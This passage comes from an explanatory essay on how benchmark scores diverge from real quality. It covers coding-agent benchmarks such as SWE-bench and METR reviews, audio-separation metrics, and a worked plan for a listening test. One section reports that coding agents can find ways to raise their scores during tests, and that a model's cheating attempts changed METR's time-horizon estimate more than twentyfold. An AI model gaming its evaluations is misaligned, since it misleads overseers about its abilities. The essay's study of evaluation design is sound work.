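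Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the evidence that tests and maintainers disagree comes from those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the existing tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original developers spent on such tasks. An agent that gets most of the way to a usable patch is still useful, but a pass rate doesn't show how much work remains.

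In a much larger follow-up by METR (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so their standards were either strict or inconsistent.

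METR adjusted for this by dividing the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches approved scored 50 per cent. Even then, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Reviewers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to meet the standard. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

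It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only the best models available at the time of their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

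In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For instance, the tests for one problem required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of its 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. Sound separation has a similar fault when a generative system produces the right sound but gets a very low SDR because its waveform differs slightly from the reference.

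In METR's follow-up, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The audit's findings can still hold, because a test can be unfair in principle even if the particular patches it rejected were also wrong. METR's sample was also small and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, so this material was apparently in their training data. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass even an unfair test, so scores can rise without the model getting better at programming.

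OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers considered insufficient checking the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while a review assisted by AI agents found it in 4.1 per cent. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Because the tests can reject correct solutions as well as accept incomplete ones, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 20 per cent is the models' fault.

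These benchmarks lack what social scientists have long called *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. The review suggests that the weakness is widespread, although a poorly justified benchmark may still rank models correctly. It calls for better practices and reporting, and provides a checklist for benchmark developers.

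### When the system can act on the scorer

SDR and PSNR fail mostly because they don't measure what a sound or a picture contains. A separation system can learn to exploit a flaw in a score during training, as the PESQ networks did. But it only receives a mixture and a query and returns a waveform, so it can't investigate how it will be graded. A coding agent can run programs and read files while it works, so it may find a way to raise its score during the test, even if nobody trained it on that score.

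A June evaluation by METR (2026) shows how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated attempts at cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
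| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The uncertainty is large even under a single rule. The 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 40 hours when cheating counts as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours when METR leaves those attempts out. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two researchers who calculate SI-SDR from the same output and reference will get the same number, even if they learn little from it about the typewriter. METR's estimates from the same set of attempts, by contrast, differ by a factor of more than 20, and the evaluators could choose between them only because they had looked at how the model reached its answers.

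## How to design an evaluation that exposes the gap

Suppose a company that makes software for film editors has to choose between two hypothetical separators, A and B, that take text queries. On an ordinary test set of 400 queries, A has a mean SDR of 12.5 dB and B has 11.7 dB. The company wants to know whether A would also be better for editors.

### Deciding what matters before seeing the scores

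Before running either system, the team writes down what editors need and which failures are worst. Editors will mostly lay the sounds under music or dialogue, so leftover noise from other sources matters more than slight damage to the sound they want, and getting the wrong sound is worse than either. An archive restoring old recordings might care more about damage.

A team that has already seen the results can often find a weighting that makes its favourite win. The URGENT challenges, a series of speech enhancement contests, show how much the weighting can matter. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 21 entries and 13 measures, one of which was listeners' ratings. The organisers ranked the entries on each measure. The published totals match what you get by averaging these ranks within five groups of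 measures and then averaging the five results, which gives listeners' ratings a fifth of the weight.

The winner had an average rank of 2.43 and the runner-up 2.90. If each of the 13 measures had counted equally, the two would have tied, because both sets of ranks add up to 34. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so a team should choose one in advance and publish the separate results.

### Confusable pairs and absent sounds

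The team adds 100 mixtures, each made of two equally loud sounds that people easily confuse, such as tap dancing and typing, or a hair dryer and a vacuum cleaner. The team queries each mixture once for each sound. A system that ignores the query and always returns the same sound will get only one of the two right, which a single query might not reveal.

Embeddings can help find pairs of sounds that are easy to confuse, but people should check the pairs. Otherwise the test will mostly contain pairs that confuse one embedding model, which is unfair to any system built on that model. The people checking can use the question about easily confused sounds that SAM Audio Judge's raters answered.

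Another 100 clips don't contain the requested sound. The right output is silence, and SDR doesn't work here because the reference has no energy. The team instead counts a false extraction whenever the output is less than 20 dB quieter than the mixture. A makes 41 false extractions and B makes 23.

The DCASE separation contest added mixtures with no target sound in 2026. According to DCASE's *Spatial Semantic Segmentation of Sound Scenes*, a system scores 0 dB on such a mixture if it returns a sound, and the average leaves out mixtures where it correctly returns nothing. The set used for ranking had 1,512 mixtures and 2,772 target sounds, which suggests that about 252 mixtures had no target, as in the development test set. If so, the winner's 33 false outputs lowered its score from about 15.3 to 14.9 dB, and another entry's 119 lowered its score by about 1.1 dB.

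This rule penalizes the same mistake more heavily in systems with higher average scores. Thirty-three false outputs lower a 15 dB average by about 0.4 dB, but a 7 dB average by only 0.2 dB. The organisers also publish a separate count of false outputs, which doesn't have this problem.

### Scores for every clip, and a count of wrong sounds

For every clip, the team computes SDR, SIR, SAR and the CLAP score, a semantic measure. It also computes the output's SI-SDR against the clean recording of each sound in the mixture, and counts the output as wrong if the score is higher for a sound the user didn't request than for the one they did. If either system generated new recordings, the team would need to make this comparison with embeddings or by ear, because SI-SDR can be very low even when the output is the right sound.

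The evaluator mustn't pair outputs with references by best fit, because that would hide swapped sounds.

These are the invented results for the 200 queries on confusable pairs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sound returned | 36 | 16 |
| Mean SDR, all clips | 8.0 dB | 8.0 dB |
| Mean SDR, right sound returned | 12.0 dB | 9.6 dB |
| Mean SIR, right sound returned | 15 dB | 20 dB |
| Mean SAR, right sound returned | 15 dB | 10 dB |
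| Mean CLAP score, all clips | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The overall means are equal even though A returned the wrong sound more than twice as often, because its other outputs matched the references more closely. When B returned the right sound, its output contained less of the other sound than A's did, but the right sound was more distorted. A histogram of the SDRs would show two clusters for each system, one around −10 dB for the wrong sounds and another around 10 dB for the rest.

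Both systems processed the same clips, so the team can compare them clip by clip. Both failed on 8 clips, only A failed on 28, and only B failed on 8. If a lone failure were equally likely to come from either system, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen about once in 800 tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because two queries on the same mixture aren't independent.

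The 2026 DCASE ranking involved a similar trade-off. It used the version of class-aware SDR that allows several sounds of the same class, and a missed sound or a false label still counted as 0 dB, as in 2025. DCASE gives these results for the first and third teams, out of 2,772 target sounds:

| | Ranking score | SDR gain on correctly labelled sounds | Missed sounds | False sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
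| First (AIST) | 14.93 dB | 20.15 dB | 530 | 266 |
| Third (Mitsubishi) | 12.94 dB | 15.96 dB | 286 | 229 |

The winner separated the sounds it found about 4 dB better than the third-placed system, which outweighed missing almost twice as many in the ranking score. The winner may suit someone who wants clean tracks and will check them by ear, but the third-placed system would be better for a device that has to detect every doorbell. The ranking score doesn't show which system is better for a given use, but readers can use the separate columns to decide.

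### Listening where the measures disagree

Nobody on the team has time to listen to every clip, so the team starts with the clips whose SDR and CLAP ranks differ most. For each clip, the team subtracts A's SDR from B's. It ranks the differences from 1 to 200, then does the same with the CLAP scores. If a clip ranks 10th by SDR difference and 185th by CLAP difference, its two ranks differ by 175.

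The team listens to the 20 clips with the largest disagreement in each direction, mixed with 20 random ones. The listeners don't know which system produced an output or why a clip is on the list. For each output, they note whether it has the wrong sound, leftover sound, missing parts, damage or no audible fault.

Suppose that on the 20 clips where SDR favoured A and the CLAP score favoured B, 13 of A's outputs contain audible typing or another unwanted sound. On the 20 clips where the CLAP score favoured A and SDR favoured B, 9 of A's outputs contain only the requested sound but are missing part of it, such as several taps. The CLAP score can't detect missing taps, so the team adds a question about completeness to its listening test.

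The 40 chosen clips show what kinds of error the scores miss, but not how often. The random clips give a rough idea of how often, and only they are likely to reveal faults that both measures miss.

Ranking whole systems by both proxy scores and listeners' ratings can also expose the gap. In the 2024 URGENT contest, one entry came first on DNSMOS and second on NISQA, two models that predict listeners' ratings. Actual listeners ranked it 18th of 23, counting the baseline and the untreated recordings, and a speech recogniser got only 41 per cent of the words right in the entry's processed speech. Another entry came 10th on SDR but second with listeners.

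### Keeping a measure and some clips in reserve

The team should also choose one measure that neither developer has used for training or selection. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) adjusted the outputs of seven speech enhancement systems to raise the ratings of four judge models together. All four ratings rose for every system, but the ratings from a fifth judge model, which was not used in the adjustment, changed by at most 0.03 points.

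Eleven listeners also heard no improvement in the adjusted outputs of two of the systems. The test used only ten clips, so it can't rule out small changes, but its statistical bounds suggest the adjustment changed quality by at most 4.3 points out of 100, about half the difference between the two systems.

The adjustment would still have moved the contest's baseline from 13th to 6th on a public leaderboard for URGENT 2026. That year, the top six entries on automatic measures went on to a listening test. Combining several measures is therefore poor protection against a developer who optimises all of them. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organisers keep the judge models used for ranking secret.

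SAM Audio Judge would not have been a safe reserve measure for the 2026 DCASE contest, because the rules allowed entrants to use it in development. The company should ask both developers which measures they used in development. Once the company has used a reserve measure to help decide which version to keep, it needs a new one for the next comparison.

Test clips need the same protection. One DCASE entry labelled 74.9 per cent of mixtures correctly on the development test set but only 52.6 per cent on the evaluation set. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 4 (2026)* reports that a baseline that also used spatial information for labelling scored 8.49 dB on the development set, compared with 8.17 dB for the simpler baseline. On the evaluation set, the two scored 6.76 and 6.77 dB.

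A reserve measure still can't replace listeners. In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) checked how often six judge models matched people's judgements of which of two systems was better, or whether they were tied. The best model matched people on 77 per cent of pairs in one dataset. In a second dataset, a different model did best, at 66 per cent. Compared with the best single model, averaging all six raised agreement to 80 per cent in the first dataset but lowered it to 41 per cent in the second.

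### How many judgements the listening test needs

The final test is a blind comparison of A and B. Suppose listeners truly prefer B 60 per cent of the time. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a preference in either direction when there is none. The number of independent judgements it needs is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

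The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The square roots measure how much a single judgement varies if the true preference is 50 or 60 per cent. Smaller preferences take many more judgements to detect, about 783 for a 55 per cent preference compared with 47 for a 70 per cent preference.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people mind leftover sound more than others. Judgements of the same clip also tend to agree. If each listener judges m clips and k listeners judge each clip, the team has to multiply n by roughly

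1 + (m − 1)ρ_L + (k − 1)ρ_C

where ρ_L is the correlation between two judgements by one listener, and ρ_C the correlation between two listeners' judgements of one clip. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.1, and 20 listeners judge 20 clips each, so that two people hear each of the 200 confusable clips. The factor is 2.05, so the team needs 398 judgements and gets 400.

Ten listeners judging 100 clips each would give 1,000 judgements, but only about as much information as 157 independent ones. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking each person for more answers. The two correlations behind this estimate are guesses, and a small pilot test could improve them.

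### What to ask the listeners

The listeners read the query, hear the mixture, and then hear the two outputs in random order. As in the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, the team first makes the clips equally loud, so that nobody prefers an output just for its volume. The listeners then choose an output in answer to each of four questions:

- Which output better matches the request, with nothing missing?
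- Which has less of the other sounds?
- Which sounds less damaged?
- Which would you use in a film?

Asking listeners to rate only quality can miss a serious failure. In the URGENT 2025 contest, one generative system had the second-highest average rating of 13 systems, 3.34 out of 5. In *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that its speech sounds matched the original less well than any other system's, and they heard many invented speech sounds in a sample of its English and German outputs. The raters had judged quality without a clean recording for comparison.

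The team also includes a few checks that present the clean recording and the mixture as the two outputs, and discards answers from anyone who repeatedly chooses the mixture. Rejections can mean collecting many more ratings. Sach and colleagues initially accepted 82 per cent of ratings in their English test but only 29 per cent in their Japanese one. At those rates, getting eight usable ratings per clip takes about 10 attempts in English and 28 in Japanese.

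Suppose the 400 judgements come out like this, with intervals that allow for the factor of 2.05:

| Question | Chose B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better match with the request | 59% | 52–66% |
| Less of the other sounds | 70% | 64–76% |
| Less damage | 36% | 29–43% |
| Would use in a film | 61% | 54–68% |

Listeners hear less unwanted sound but more damage in B's output, which matches the SIR and SAR scores, and on balance they prefer B for this job. The result applies to confusable mixtures. Listeners might prefer A on ordinary clips, where A has a higher SDR and both systems rarely return the wrong sound, so the company may want to repeat the test on those clips.

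### A rule for conflicting results

The team wrote its decision rule before the test:

1. If the 95 per cent interval for "would use in a film" excludes 50 per cent, the preferred system wins.
2. The team declares no winner if that system returns the wrong sound, or responds to a query for an absent one, at least 5 percentage points more often than its rival. It reports the trade-off instead.
3. If listeners show no clear preference, the system that returns fewer wrong sounds wins, provided the difference is at least 5 points. Otherwise, the team calls it a tie and chooses by speed or price.
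4. SDR, the CLAP score and judge models can't overrule the listeners. If they conflict, the team listens to more of the clips concerned.

B wins under this rule. Listeners prefer it, it returned the wrong sound on 8 per cent of the confusable queries compared with A's 18 per cent, and it responded to fewer queries for absent sounds. If an archive made damage its main question, listeners would favour A, but A's wrong sounds would trigger the second rule. The archive could still use A if someone checked each output.

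The 5-point limit is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops the team from adjusting it to suit the result. Kusunoki and colleagues similarly treated systems as tied when their average ratings differed by no more than 0.125 points, a limit they based partly on the smallest difference a statistical test could detect in their data.

### Cost, and a place for SDR

At a minute per judgement, the test takes less than seven hours of listening in total. Preparing the confusable pairs and auditing the clips would probably cost more than paying the listeners. The number of ratings rises quickly with more systems, though. In URGENT 2024, eight people rated each of 300 clips for 21 entries, the baseline and the untreated recordings, for a total of 55,200 ratings.

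To save money, the organisers of the 2026 contest had people hear only the leading entries. They used automatic measures to choose six finalists, then used listeners' ratings and comparisons to decide the final order (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*). This can exclude a good system before anyone hears it. When the 2024 ranking is recalculated without its listening test, the entry that listeners rated second drops to seventh, so a cut-off at six would have eliminated it.

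*Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods (2024)* describes how the organisers of an earlier contest, CHiME-7 UDASE, reduced their dependence on any one measure by selecting the top three entries by DNSMOS and the top three by SI-SDR. This gave four systems, two of which had qualified on only one of the measures. A company with ten candidates could do the same with SDR and a semantic measure.

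SDR is still useful during development, when a team may need to compare thousands of versions and can't have people listen to each. The published 2024 ranks imply that SDR ordered about 79 per cent of pairs the same way listeners did, compared with about 83 per cent for the 12 automatic measures together and about 73 per cent for DNSMOS alone. SDR would probably do worse on text queries, because some of those pairs were easy to order and speech enhancement gives a system little opportunity to return the wrong kind of sound.

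The company's developers can therefore run SDR on every version and count the wrong sounds on the confusable pairs, which takes almost no extra work once the clips exist. A sudden drop in SDR would alert them to a fault, and a rise in the count would alert them to a system that is getting cleaner by returning the wrong sound more often. They need the listening test only before choosing a system or claiming that one is better.
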